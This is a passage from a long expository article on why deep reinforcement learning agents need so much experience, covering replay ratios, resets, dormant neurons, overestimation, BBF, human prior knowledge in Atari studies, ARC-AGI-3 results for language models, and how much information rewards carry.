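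Moving targets are the most likely cause of dormant neurons. When Sokar and colleagues trained a network to classify images, the number of dormant neurons fell while the labels stayed fixed and jumped each time the labels were shuffled. An agent trained on a fixed set of recorded games still developed dormant neurons, but the number fell when fixed random targets replaced the bootstrapped ones.

They also tested plasticity directly. They trained a DQN network with many dormant neurons to imitate a much better network, and trained a fresh network to do the same. The fresh network kept improving while the old one got worse.

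Their remedy, ReDo, reinitialises the weights coming into each dormant neuron and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the network's output barely changes. On 17 Atari games, DQN with ReDo benefited from a higher replay ratio instead of collapsing. Dormancy and poor performance both increase with the replay ratio, but Sokar and colleagues say it is difficult to assert conclusively that one explains the other.

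### Runaway values

A third possible cause is overestimation, a problem older than deep learning. The target in Q-learning uses the highest of several noisy estimates, which is usually one that is too high. If five moves are all truly worth 10 and each estimate is off by a point or so, the highest estimate will on average be above 10. Bootstrapping then passes the excess back to earlier states, and more updates on the same data give it more opportunities to grow.

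Chen and colleagues describe a version specific to networks like DQN's. If pressing fire earns a reward, the update raises the value of firing in that state and also in the next one, because the two screens look nearly the same. The maximum at the next state is then likely to be the value of firing, so the target rises and the cycle repeats. If the agent replays one such transition repeatedly, the estimate can climb towards r/(1 − γ). With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, that is 100, even though the reward may come only once. Their agent breaks the loop by excluding the action just taken from the target's maximum after a reward. This must sometimes rule out the best move, but the agent's Atari 100k results suggest that the restriction can be worthwhile.

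The problem is worse in robot control, where actions are continuous and the network must estimate the value of many actions the agent has never tried. In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment of training heavily on early data, using 1,000 transitions from a task in which a robot finger spins an object. The estimated values grew unrealistically large as training continued, even for states and actions in the data. They grew much less when the researchers pushed the policy to stay near actions it had already tried. The researchers suspect that overestimates for untried actions start the growth and that the optimiser's momentum keeps it going.

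They then rescaled the value network's last features to a fixed length, which stops the early layers from producing ever larger numbers. This change takes one line of code. When they repeated the experiment, the agent began learning immediately, even after 100,000 early updates. Across 15 Control Suite tasks, this method did about as well with eight updates per step as periodic resets did with 32.

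### Which diagnosis is right?

Overfitting should produce accurate values on the data the network has seen and poor ones elsewhere. Hussing and colleagues found very inaccurate values on the training data, which is hard to reconcile with the primacy-bias account. They also found that agents could recover from heavy early training, given enough time and new data, whereas Nikishin and colleagues saw no recovery. The two groups used different tasks and different amounts of early data, so their disagreement about recovery may mean little.

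Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting*, defend a version of the overfitting view. They measure the gap between Q and its target on transitions held out from training, and recommend choosing whichever regularisation keeps that gap small. A simple method that made this choice during training worked well across two sets of robot-control tasks. Hussing and colleagues answer that a poor fit to the training data needs an explanation other than overfitting. Chen and colleagues think several mechanisms reinforce one another. They find that a few weights in each layer grow far larger than the rest, and that this imbalance worsens as the replay ratio rises from 1 to 4.

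The success of resets doesn't show which explanation is correct, because new weights remove overfitted features, dormant neurons, oversized weights and inflated values all at once. Nikishin and colleagues themselves show a run in which the values had exploded and a reset fixed the problem. For robot control, the evidence for runaway values seems the strongest of the three. It is less convincing for Atari, where the agent has at most 18 actions and regularly tries all of them. Moving targets and dormant neurons have better direct support there.

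### Pushing the replay ratio up

Researchers improved agents before they agreed on why frequent updates hurt learning. In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Breaking the Replay Ratio Barrier*, D'Oro, Schwarzer and colleagues (2023) treat each update as reducing the network's plasticity, or ability to learn. At a high replay ratio, the network loses this ability before the agent has collected enough data. D'Oro and colleagues therefore reset the network more often at higher replay ratios, which let them train with about ten times the usual number of updates.

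The Atari agent SR-SPR reinitialises its last layers completely but moves its convolutional layers only 20% of the way towards random weights, so that it keeps most of what it has learned about the screen. It could use 16 updates per step without getting worse. Its interquartile mean on Atari 100k was 63%, against 34% for the published version of SPR. At 16 updates per step, training on one game used a quarter of a high-end GPU for about 24 hours.

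### BBF, part by part

BBF starts from SR-SPR and makes eight updates per step. It resets every 40,000 updates, or every 5,000 steps, which is about five and a half minutes of play. Most of its parts already existed. *Bigger, Better, Faster* tests the effect of removing each one, with 15 runs per game at both two and eight updates per step.

BBF's most visible change is to replace DQN's three convolutional layers with a 15-layer network and make each layer four times as wide. A larger network is not enough by itself, since SR-SPR's scores peaked at one or two times the standard width and then collapsed, while BBF's kept improving up to four times. At every width, the old three-layer design has about 50% more parameters than the new one and scores lower, so the arrangement of the layers matters more than the number of parameters.

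The larger network needs stronger resets. BBF's resets move its convolutional layers 50% of the way towards random weights, which works better than SR-SPR's 20%, and removing resets clearly hurts performance. BBF also uses *weight decay*, which constantly pulls the weights towards zero. Weight decay matters more at eight updates per step than at two, which is consistent with it limiting the damage from heavy reuse.

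After each reset, BBF lowers the return length n from 10 to 3 over the first 10,000 updates and raises the discount factor from 0.97 to 0.997. Longer returns carry rewards back faster but settle on less accurate values, so BBF uses them while the new weights are still poor. Lowering n this way works better than fixing it at 3 or 10, which is good evidence that slow propagation of rewards does hurt these agents' performance. The discount factor rises for a similar reason, and this also works better than a fixed value. A reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 5% of its value at first and 74% later.

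BBF keeps SPR's extra task of predicting its own future representations, and scores fall substantially without it. The agent uses these predictions only to train its network, not to plan, so BBF still counts as model-free. BBF also needs a target network, whose weights are a running average of the main network's recent weights. Several earlier Atari 100k agents had dropped the target network as unnecessary or even harmful, but with BBF's larger network it is critical at every replay ratio.

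BBF removes the random noise that SPR and SR-SPR add to their last layers for exploration. The noise multiplies the arithmetic for each pass through the network by 2.5, and removing it did not change the scores significantly. Partly because of this removal, BBF trains on one game in ten hours on half a GPU, slightly less GPU time than SR-SPR uses at 16 updates per step.

Both agents improve as the replay ratio rises, and at each ratio BBF is about 45 points ahead on the interquartile mean. BBF's lead therefore comes from its network and training method, and more frequent updates provide a further gain. BBF's components also helped on 29 games outside the benchmark, mostly by more than they did on the benchmark's 26, so they are not just tuned to those 26. On both sets of games, BBF roughly matched a DQN that had 500 times as much experience. The original DQN clearly left most of its data's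 value unused, but the two agents differ in far too many ways to credit the replay ratio alone.

Reuse also seems to matter less when data is plentiful. With two updates per step, SPR and SR-SPR stagnated as training went on, and SR-SPR's advantage had faded by a million steps. BBF stayed ahead of both.

### One large network or five smaller ones

BBF gained from a larger network, and Feigenbaum and colleagues tried a still larger one, widening BBF's layers by another factor of five. They compared this wider network with MeanQ-BBF, the ensemble of five ordinary BBF networks, using two updates per step and five runs per game.

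| Agent | Parameters | IQM | GPU time relative to BBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBF | 39 million | 84% | 1 |
| Enlarged BBF | about 210 million | 72% | 14.0 |
| MeanQ-BBF | 195 million | 96% | 8.1 |

The enlarged network needed 14 times as much computation as the original and played worse. Feigenbaum and colleagues think it overfitted. The ensemble had nearly as many parameters but did better, because it averages the five networks' estimates, both to choose actions and to compute targets. Averaging cancels some of the noise that would otherwise affect the maximum, so MeanQ-BBF doesn't need a target network. Each network has its own replay buffer and draws its own batches, which keeps their errors from becoming too similar.

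Computation grows faster than the number of networks. Each of the five networks uses all five estimates to compute its targets, so every training step takes 25 target evaluations, compared with one for BBF. The gain also varied by game, and the ensemble beat BBF on 15 of the 26.

A higher replay ratio appears to give the same improvement with less computation. BBF's original score of 104.5% came from eight updates per step, only four times as many as in the table. The comparison is rough because that score and the ensemble's come from different laboratories. Feigenbaum and colleagues expect the ensemble to benefit from more updates too, but they lacked the computing budget to try.

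### Robot control since BBF

In robot control, changes to the network now provide much of the benefit that used to come from resets. *SimBa* (2024) trained SAC with a redesigned network at 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates per step, and performance rose with each increase, without any resets. Adding resets raised it further. BRO, a rival agent that relies on resets, learned nothing useful without them at any replay ratio. *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025), a survey, reports a more modest result for CrossQ, another relative of SAC. With both its activations and its weights normalised, CrossQ could use up to five updates per step without resets.

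BRO's results are also a reason to enlarge the network instead of raising the replay ratio. In *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (2024), a network with 5 million parameters and one update per step beat one with 1 million parameters and 15 updates per step, and ran five times faster. Feigenbaum and colleagues found the opposite when they enlarged BBF, but BRO's networks are far smaller, and BBF had already benefited from a larger network. If extra updates partly substitute for a network that can learn more from each one, a well-designed larger network is the better choice, up to a size that seems to differ between tasks.

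*A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) attributes primacy bias to the constant replay of old transitions. Its remedy includes forgetting some early experience. On five of the hardest Control Suite tasks, with simulated dogs and humanoids, an enlarged OBAC agent performed about as well as SimBa and BRO, and adding the new method made it better than both. The forgetting presumably has to be gradual, since Nikishin and colleagues found that emptying the buffer was very harmful.

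Nearly all these results come from simulators without noise, where the same action in the same state always has the same effect. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, added random noise to the agent's observations or actions. They trained SAC on three tasks for a million steps, at one, four and eight updates per step, and reset some of the agents every 200,000 steps. Resets helped on the two harder tasks, and helped more as observation noise increased. They didn't help on the easiest task, where a little noise even seemed to preserve plasticity.

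Bordne and Biedenkapp also measured plasticity during training by checking how well the network could learn small random changes to its own outputs. Most of the plasticity loss came early, as the primacy-bias account would predict. But in the hardest noisy settings, the usual cause of failure was runaway values. Layer normalisation should restrain such values, yet agents with both layer normalisation and resets did worse than agents with resets alone at all three levels of observation noise.

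## What human players know before they start

Frequent updates and resets brought agents to the human median on Atari 100k, which allows about two hours of play. People learn many games in far less time than that. Weak starting assumptions, the second cause of slow learning that Botvinick and colleagues name, may account for much of the remaining difference. The argument has three premises:

1. A learner with weaker assumptions has more hypotheses to rule out, so it needs more data.
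2. A generic neural network assumes very little about its task.
3. People assume a lot about a new game before they start, and most of it is right.

If all three hold, people should need less data than a network does, even if both learn equally well from what they see.

### Why assumptions save data

Suppose a learner starts with N candidate explanations of a game, and each new observation has at least a probability ε of contradicting any given wrong one. After m independent observations, the expected number of wrong explanations left is at most N(1 − ε)ᵐ. To bring that below a small number δ, it is enough to have

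m ≥ (1/ε) ln(N/δ)

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, a thousand candidates require about 115 observations and a million require about 184. Cutting the number of candidates therefore reduces the data needed only logarithmically, while doubling ε halves it. ε depends on what the player does. Someone who never touches the door in a game can't rule out any theory about doors.

A neural network has no list of candidates to cross off, so this is only a rough guide. The usual statistical account is the *bias-variance trade-off*:

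expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error that comes from the learner's assumptions, and variance is the error that comes from the particular sample it learns from. A straight line fitted to ten noisy points changes little from one sample to another, while a flexible curve can pass through every point, noise included, and so changes a lot. The line does better if the true relation is straight, but if the relation bends, the line stays wrong however many points are added. Botvinick and colleagues similarly qualify their argument by saying that strong assumptions speed up learning only if they fit the task.

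Even DQN assumes something, since its convolutional layers spare it from learning separately what a ball looks like in each corner of the screen.

### How fast people learn Atari games

For *Human Learning in Atari*, Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017) recruited 127 people online and had each play one unfamiliar Atari game for at least 15 minutes. The players knew only that they could use the arrow keys and the space bar. The researchers picked Frostbite and Venture because people beat the final scores of Double DQN (a DQN variant that reduces overestimation) in those games. They also picked Amidar and Stargunner, where the network ends up ahead.

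People scored above random play within a minute. In three of the four games they reached the level of DeepMind's games tester within 15 minutes, and in Amidar they were approaching that level. In all four, they took only a few minutes to pass Double DQN's score after 25 million frames, or 115 hours of play. The plots show each person's best score so far, whereas the tester's score is an average, so the comparison somewhat favors the players.

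Tsividis and colleagues concede that comparing hours of play is unfair, because people start with a working visual system and the network has to learn to see. They therefore also compared how quickly each improved from the same score. Double DQN needed 69 hours of play to get from its 10-million-frame score to its 25-million-frame score, while people passed both scores within minutes. This comparison only partly corrects the unfairness, since a network may reach a given score while still seeing the game poorly.

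They then varied what players knew about Frostbite, in which the player jumps between ice floes and builds an igloo. One group played with the animals blurred into unrecognizable shapes. Another read the original manual first, and a third first watched a video of less than 90 seconds showing someone else playing fairly well.

| Condition | Players | Mean score in first episode |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 71 | 356 |
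| Animals blurred | 63 | 417 |
| Watched a video first | 72 | 1,144 |
| Read the manual first | 72 | 1,848 |

Ordinary players took about five minutes to reach the scores that the last two groups got in their first episode. The manual mostly describes the objects and the goal and gives no moves to copy, so its effect suggests that people use such information to form a mental model of the game.

Blurring the animals made no significant difference. Knowing about real birds is little help in Frostbite, where a bird can push a person around. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) also notes that novices sometimes wrongly infer that the fish are harmful. But players could still easily recognise the water, ice floes and igloo, so the blur removed only a small part of what they knew.

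### Removing the cues one at a time

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, removed much more. They built a platform game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and enemies. They then redrew it in several ways, nearly always leaving the underlying game unchanged. For each version, they recruited 120 new players online, gave them up to 30 minutes and told them nothing about the goal.

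| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Turned sideways, so that things fall across the screen | about 3 | – |
| Arrow keys reversed | about 3 | – |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects drawn as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space drawn to resemble platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as enemies drawn as coins | 6.1 | 13.7 |
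| As with the disguised empty space, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All visual cues about objects hidden | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door, but only 42 of 120 players did in the version with plain blocks. The largest single effects came from hiding which things were objects and from making similar things look different, so general expectations seem to matter more than knowing what a key is for. That knowledge still mattered here, unlike the identity of the animals in Frostbite, probably because this game's key and door behave as players would expect.

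The last version was probably harder than its 20-minute average suggests. Many people gave up, even after Dubey and colleagues raised the pay from $1 to $2.25, and many of those who finished said they had to memorise the game.

Dubey and colleagues also note that infants acquire these expectations in roughly the order of their importance in the game. A primitive idea of objects appears by about two months, sorting by similarity at three to five months, and quick recognition of particular objects around 18 to 24 months. The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on a few categories in one game, and players lost almost the same amount of time when they could not rely on similarity as when they could not rely on the idea of objects.

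To check whether redrawing a game simply makes it harder to see, Dubey and colleagues trained an agent on redrawn versions of a smaller game, because the full one was too hard for any agent they had. A3C, a standard parallel method, could not solve even the smaller game within 10 million steps, so they used an agent that rewards itself for reaching situations it cannot predict. Hiding the objects' meanings, the objects themselves or the platforms made no significant difference to this agent, but it needed nearly twice as many interactions when similar things no longer looked alike. They attribute this to the agent's convolutional layers, which build in the assumption that things that look alike matter in the same way.

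Visual knowledge alone is unlikely to explain why people needed so much less experience than the agent. In a pilot experiment with the smaller game, 40 people finished in about 3,000 key presses, while the agent needed about 4 million, roughly 1,300 times as many. Hiding every visual cue about objects in the larger game slowed people by a factor of 11. The comparison is rough because the two games differ. Players of the masked game still knew how falling and arrow keys work, that a game has a goal, and how to remember what they had tried.

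Assumptions can also make people play worse. In another small game, Dubey and colleagues showed 30 people a robot and a princess and hid rewards in the empty space around them. People went straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Building the assumptions in

If prior knowledge makes people learn fast, an agent with similar knowledge should learn fast too. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes such an agent, called EMPA, and compares it with 300 people on 90 simple video games. Each person played six games, which gave 20 players per game. The researchers drew every object as a coloured block and shuffled the colours between players, so that players could not infer what an object did from how it looked.

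EMPA doesn't look at pixels. It receives a list of the objects on the screen, their positions and their contacts. It assumes that a game consists of classes of objects that move in certain ways, that objects affect one another only when they touch, and that a player wins or loses when the count of some class reaches zero. A contact can have one of 14 kinds of effect, such as destroying an object or picking it up. EMPA then uses Bayes' rule to find the rules θ that best explain the play so far:

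P(θ | play) ∝ P(play | θ) P(θ)

The prior P(θ) is uniform, so EMPA's assumptions about the rules come entirely from what its descriptions can express. With ten classes of object, they can describe over 3.6 × 10³⁷ games. By the earlier formula, though, this many candidates would need only about five times as many observations as a million candidates would.

EMPA plans some routes just to bring together two kinds of object that it has not yet seen touch, so that its observations are informative. It is a model-based agent because it chooses its moves by simulating them in its current best guess at how the game works.

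The study measured learning efficiency as the fraction of levels completed multiplied by the number of levels completed per step. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games and higher than theirs on roughly two-thirds. Double DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. Rainbow did no better on average. In a game called Bait, where the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key, EMPA and the median person finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps. Double DQN needed 250,000 steps for the first two levels and did not solve the rest within a million.

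Tsividis and colleagues don't present this comparison as fair, since people usually finished within 1,000 steps, when Double DQN and Rainbow are still moving at random by design. Comparing EMPA with altered versions of itself is more informative. When the researchers replaced its planned exploration with epsilon-greedy exploration, it failed on many games, about as often as Double DQN did, although it could still represent the same objects and rules. Weakening the planner had a similar effect. Knowledge of objects and physics therefore seems to reduce the experience an agent needs largely by helping it choose what to try next, which means a larger ε in the formula.

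The study's weak point is that EMPA's assumptions match the test so closely. All 90 games use the same description language as EMPA's hypotheses, so its strong assumptions were almost guaranteed to fit. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work as well where the match is looser. EMPA also assumes that the same contact always has the same effect, which is not true of every game.

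### Learning the assumptions

A designer doesn't have to choose the assumptions by hand if the agent learns them from earlier tasks. Botvinick and colleagues trace this idea to an experiment by the psychologist Harry Harlow, who gave monkeys a choice between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food. After six trials he brought out a new pair. After many pairs, the monkeys picked an object at random on the first trial, saw whether there was food, and chose correctly on the other five.

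*Meta-reinforcement learning* does the same with a network. Two groups, led by Wang and by Duan, proposed a version at about the same time. Their network is recurrent, which means that its activity at one step feeds into the next and can carry a memory of what has happened. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains it on a long series of related tasks. Its weights change too slowly to solve any single task, so they encode only what the tasks have in common. The network's activity then adapts to the specifics of each new task, and can do this even with the weights frozen. Wang's group reproduced the monkeys' one-trial learning this way.

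A simpler test used pairs of slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. After a network had trained on many pairs, its weights were fixed, and it could still explore a new pair and find the better machine about as well as good hand-designed methods. A network trained on pairs whose chances always added up to 100% found the better machine faster than one trained on pairs whose chances were unrelated.

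Suppose all payout chances are equally likely beforehand, and the left machine pays out three times in a row. The probability that the left machine is the better one is then 80% if the two chances are unrelated, but 94% if they must add up to 100%, because each win on the left is also evidence against the right. The network learns more from the same three pulls because it has already learned that the chances in this family of tasks add up to 100%. It would presumably be overconfident if it were given unrelated machines.

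Fast learning in these experiments depends on earlier slow learning, as it did in episodic control. An agent trained by meta-reinforcement learning therefore gathers most of its experience before it starts a new task, and it needs less experience overall only if enough later tasks resemble the ones it trained on.

### Counting the years before the first game

One objection to the whole comparison between people and agents is that people start with an advantage. An adult who learns Frostbite in ten minutes has already spent decades seeing, moving and playing, with a brain shaped by a far longer period of evolution, while DQN starts with random weights. If that earlier experience and evolution are counted, people may not be efficient learners at all.

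A 20-year-old who has been awake for 16 hours a day has about 117,000 hours of experience, or 126 times DQN's 926 hours on one game. Agent57's 78 billion frames amount to more than either, at about 361,000 hours. Evolution is harder to measure in hours, because ancestors pass on genes and not what they saw. Botvinick and colleagues regard it as the slowest in a series of learning processes, each supplying assumptions to the faster ones.

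A person's past experience helps with every new task, while DQN starts over with each game. The comparison therefore depends on how many tasks the person's 117,000 hours are divided among. Divided among just the 57 Atari games, they come to about 2,050 hours per game, over twice what DQN uses, but divided among a thousand tasks, they come to 117 hours each. People certainly use what they learned in childhood for more than a thousand things. A trained Atari network, by contrast, often fails when someone slightly changes the game it was trained on, as Tsividis and colleagues note in the EMPA study.

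The objection is a good argument against the claim that people have a better learning algorithm, which none of these experiments establishes. It is much weaker against the explanation from prior knowledge, because its premise is that people are fast thanks to what they already have. It also doesn't help someone who needs an agent for a new task and must supply all of its experience.

### Pretrained models on unfamiliar games

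Large language models now also start with prior experience, from training on huge amounts of text, code and other data. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) tests how well they learn new games. It has 135 small puzzle games, each with several levels, on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Players receive no rules or stated goal. The designers avoided text, familiar symbols and resemblances to existing games, so the games should require only basic ideas about objects, geometry, physics and other agents.

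The score measures sample efficiency by comparing action counts. For each completed level, it is roughly the human action count divided by the model's, squared. A model scores 1% on a level if it takes 100 actions and people take 10. The human count is the median among people who completed the level on their first attempt. People take fewer than five actions on some levels and about 50 on others. The median attempt at a whole game lasted 7.4 minutes.

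That baseline leaves out the people who got stuck. At least two people solved each game, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, and only 145 (42%) succeeded. A score of 100% therefore means matching the typical successful player, who is better than the typical player.

When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found no improvement in the next models. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) gives 7.8% as the best verified score in July. Part of the trouble was memory, because in the standard set-up a model can carry only its written notes from one move to the next. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6's scores tripled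 when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories.

Scores then rose quickly. The September results below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December results come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard set-up | With reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.4% | – |
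| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

At maximum effort and with its reasoning kept, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. On average, it took about 48 actions for every 100 in the baseline. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after models could solve the games.

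A model can learn these games without any change to its weights. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on an openly available model. The agent tests guesses with short runs of actions and writes confirmed rules and rejected guesses to files. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard without training on the test games. The best entry in a 2025 preview of the benchmark used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the screen, and scored 12.58%. The comparison is loose because the preview had only three hidden games.

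These results are strong evidence that a neural network with suitable prior training can learn a new game from as little experience as a person. Prior knowledge may not be the only reason, because the models also reason at length and write down explicit rules, much as EMPA does. It is also unclear how unfamiliar the games were. The *ARC-AGI-3* report suggests that developers' training data covered the two earlier ARC benchmarks, since Gemini 3 used the right colour code for those puzzles without being told it. The private games are deliberately different from the public ones, but developers could still have trained their models on similar puzzles.

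ARC-AGI-3 also sets no time limit on a model's thinking, whereas an Atari agent has a fifteenth of a second per decision. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. That is roughly 27 times the cost of the human testers, which was about $13 per game attempted. The model needed about half as many actions as people did.

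## Rewards that say little, come rarely or come late

GPT-6 Astra could learn an ARC-AGI-3 game from every change on the grid, whereas a model-free agent learns mainly from its reward. Some researchers therefore attribute the agent's need for so much experience to the reward. They can mean that each reward carries little information, that the agent rarely finds one, or that the reward comes long after the action that earned it. A task can have any one of these problems without the others, and some of them increase the experience an agent needs far more than others.

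### How many bits are in a pass or fail

Information theory measures an outcome by how surprising it is. An outcome with probability q carries log₂(1/q) bits, so a fair coin toss carries one bit and a one-in-1,024 event carries ten. Suppose an agent passes an episode with probability p and gets no other reward. A pass carries log₂(1/p) bits and a fail carries log₂(1/(1 − p)) bits. Weighting each by how often it happens gives the average, or *entropy*:

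H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

This is the most any method can learn from the reward per episode, on average. If the agent passes half the time, H is 1 bit. At p = 0.001, a pass carries about 10 bits, but 999 in 1,000 episodes fail and carry only 0.0014 bits each, so the average is 0.011 bits. An agent that passes 99.9% of the time learns just as little, since H(0.999) equals H(0.001).

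By contrast, when a language model learns from examples, each correct next word provides log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the model gave that word.

| Chance of being right | Bits from seeing the answer | Average bits from a pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 0.081 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.011 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.00018 |

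The last row roughly describes an untrained language model, because it chooses from about 100,000 words and word pieces. Rewards teach such a model very poorly, but they become competitive once it is right a good part of the time.

A rare success teaches the agent more than a common one because it is more surprising, and the formula already includes this effect. At p = 0.001, successes supply 87% of the average information, but the agent needs about a thousand episodes to get one.

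### The debate over training language models

Developers pretrain a language model to predict the next *token* (a word or part of one). Many then train it by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Toby Ord compared the two stages in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Each token provides up to 16 bits of information early in pretraining and about 3 bits later, when the model already predicts most text well. In reinforcement learning, the model may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning, or a million on long software tasks, before it gets a single pass or fail. That result provides at most one bit, which is 0.0001 bits per token over 10,000 tokens. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning gives a model 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information for the same computation.

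Ord points out that these figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn less. Bits also differ in value, since it is nearly always worth knowing whether a solution worked, but not the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

If rewards supply few bits, a small change to the network should be able to hold them. John Schulman tested this in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). LoRA is a training method that freezes the network and learns a small add-on for each weight matrix, with the add-on's size set by its *rank*. In reinforcement learning on maths problems, even rank 1 matched training all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B. The training used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so the rewards carried at most 320,000 bits, while the rank-1 add-ons have 3 million parameters in total. When the model learned from worked examples instead, small add-ons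 fell behind training all the weights once the data exceeded their capacity.

The limit of one bit holds even though each update changes millions or billions of weights. A policy-gradient update is the product of the advantage (R − b) and the direction ∇ log π. The agent could compute the direction without knowing whether its answer was right, so everything the update contains about which answers earn a reward comes from the advantage, which is a single number.

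This suggests two ways to get more information from an episode. One is to give more rewards along the way. A task with a separate pass or fail at each of T steps can supply up to T bits, and Atari games are somewhat similar. DQN's capped reward is −1, 0 or 1 at every step, which could carry up to 1.6 bits, but most of these rewards are zeros the agent could have predicted.

The other is to learn from observations. Thinking Machines notes that the one-bit limit may apply only to policy-gradient methods, since an agent that learns to predict what it will see could learn much more from each episode. One of DQN's 84 by 84 images takes 56,448 bits to store uncompressed. Most of that is redundant or irrelevant to the score, but BBF already makes some use of the rest through its extra prediction task.

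### When a few bits are enough

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, took Schulman's idea much further. They froze the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained only 13 numbers, which scale fixed random changes to its weight matrices. The whole update is 26 bytes, or 208 bits. They trained the numbers with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that samples several answers to each problem and uses their average reward as the baseline. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 numbers on worked solutions raised it only to 83%.

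Morris and colleagues think the reward gives a small but clean signal. Over repeated attempts, the features of an answer that matter correlate with higher reward, and the rest average out. A worked solution contains far more information but does not mark which parts matter, so the model has to store the useful steps along with incidental wording.

These results make it doubtful that training takes so long because the rewards supply too few bits. The run used 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each and three passes through the data, for a total of 90,000 episodes. The rewards could have carried up to 90,000 bits, but the finished update holds only 208. Most of the episodes must have either helped average out noise or supplied information the model already had.

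It is also unclear how much the model learned. Morris and colleagues suggest that it may already have had the knowledge and needed only a change of style, such as writing longer answers. In their experiments with a harder training set, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training and 91.8% after training 13 parameters, so some of the 15-point gain above may come from how the first test was set up. The gains on harder tests were still substantial. Training 13 parameters raised the average over six maths tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, and training every weight raised it to 55.2%. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models, and Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. A few hundred bits can be enough for a model that starts with almost everything it needs, but an Atari agent starts with random weights.

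In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord links the shortage of information to poor returns on computation. From OpenAI's charts for its o1 and o3 models, he estimates that a model needs 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to gain as much as it would from 100 times more computation when answering. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the estimate relies on a few points from charts with missing axis numbers. It also cites a newer training method whose scores rose more than twice as steeply as GRPO's, although at a much smaller scale. Both methods probably learned from pass-or-fail rewards, in which case the number of bits per episode cannot explain the difference.

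### Twenty choices and one rewarded path

Suppose a game consists of 20 choices between left and right, and only one of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible paths earns a reward. An agent that chooses at random needs about a million episodes, on average, to find the reward once. Each episode gives it about 0.00002 bits of information, so a million episodes give it roughly the 20 bits needed to specify 20 left-or-right choices.

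In this game the reward is uninformative because it is rare. In other tasks, rewards can be frequent and still uninformative. For example, a language model that solves half of its maths problems is rewarded often, but each reward may provide only a single bit of information after 10,000 tokens.

In the 20-choice game, even an agent that never repeated a failed path would still need about 524,000 episodes on average. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) prove a general version of this in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*. With A actions available at each of T steps, there are Aᵀ possible sequences. For any algorithm, there is some environment where it must try about half of them to have an even chance of finding the best one.

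The same game becomes trivial if each right choice earns a point immediately. One episode is then enough to learn it, because a missing point means the other direction was right.

Montezuma's Revenge is the standard example of an Atari game whose rewards are hard to find. To score at all, the player has to climb down a ladder, jump to a rope and then to a platform, climb down again, avoid a rolling skull and climb up to a key. The player loses a life by falling too far or touching the skull. DQN scored zero in the experiments that Mnih and colleagues published in 2015. A higher replay ratio would not have helped, because if every reward in the replay buffer is zero, a network that predicts zero everywhere already fits the data perfectly. The agent needs other guidance, such as recordings of human play or an intrinsic reward for reaching new places.

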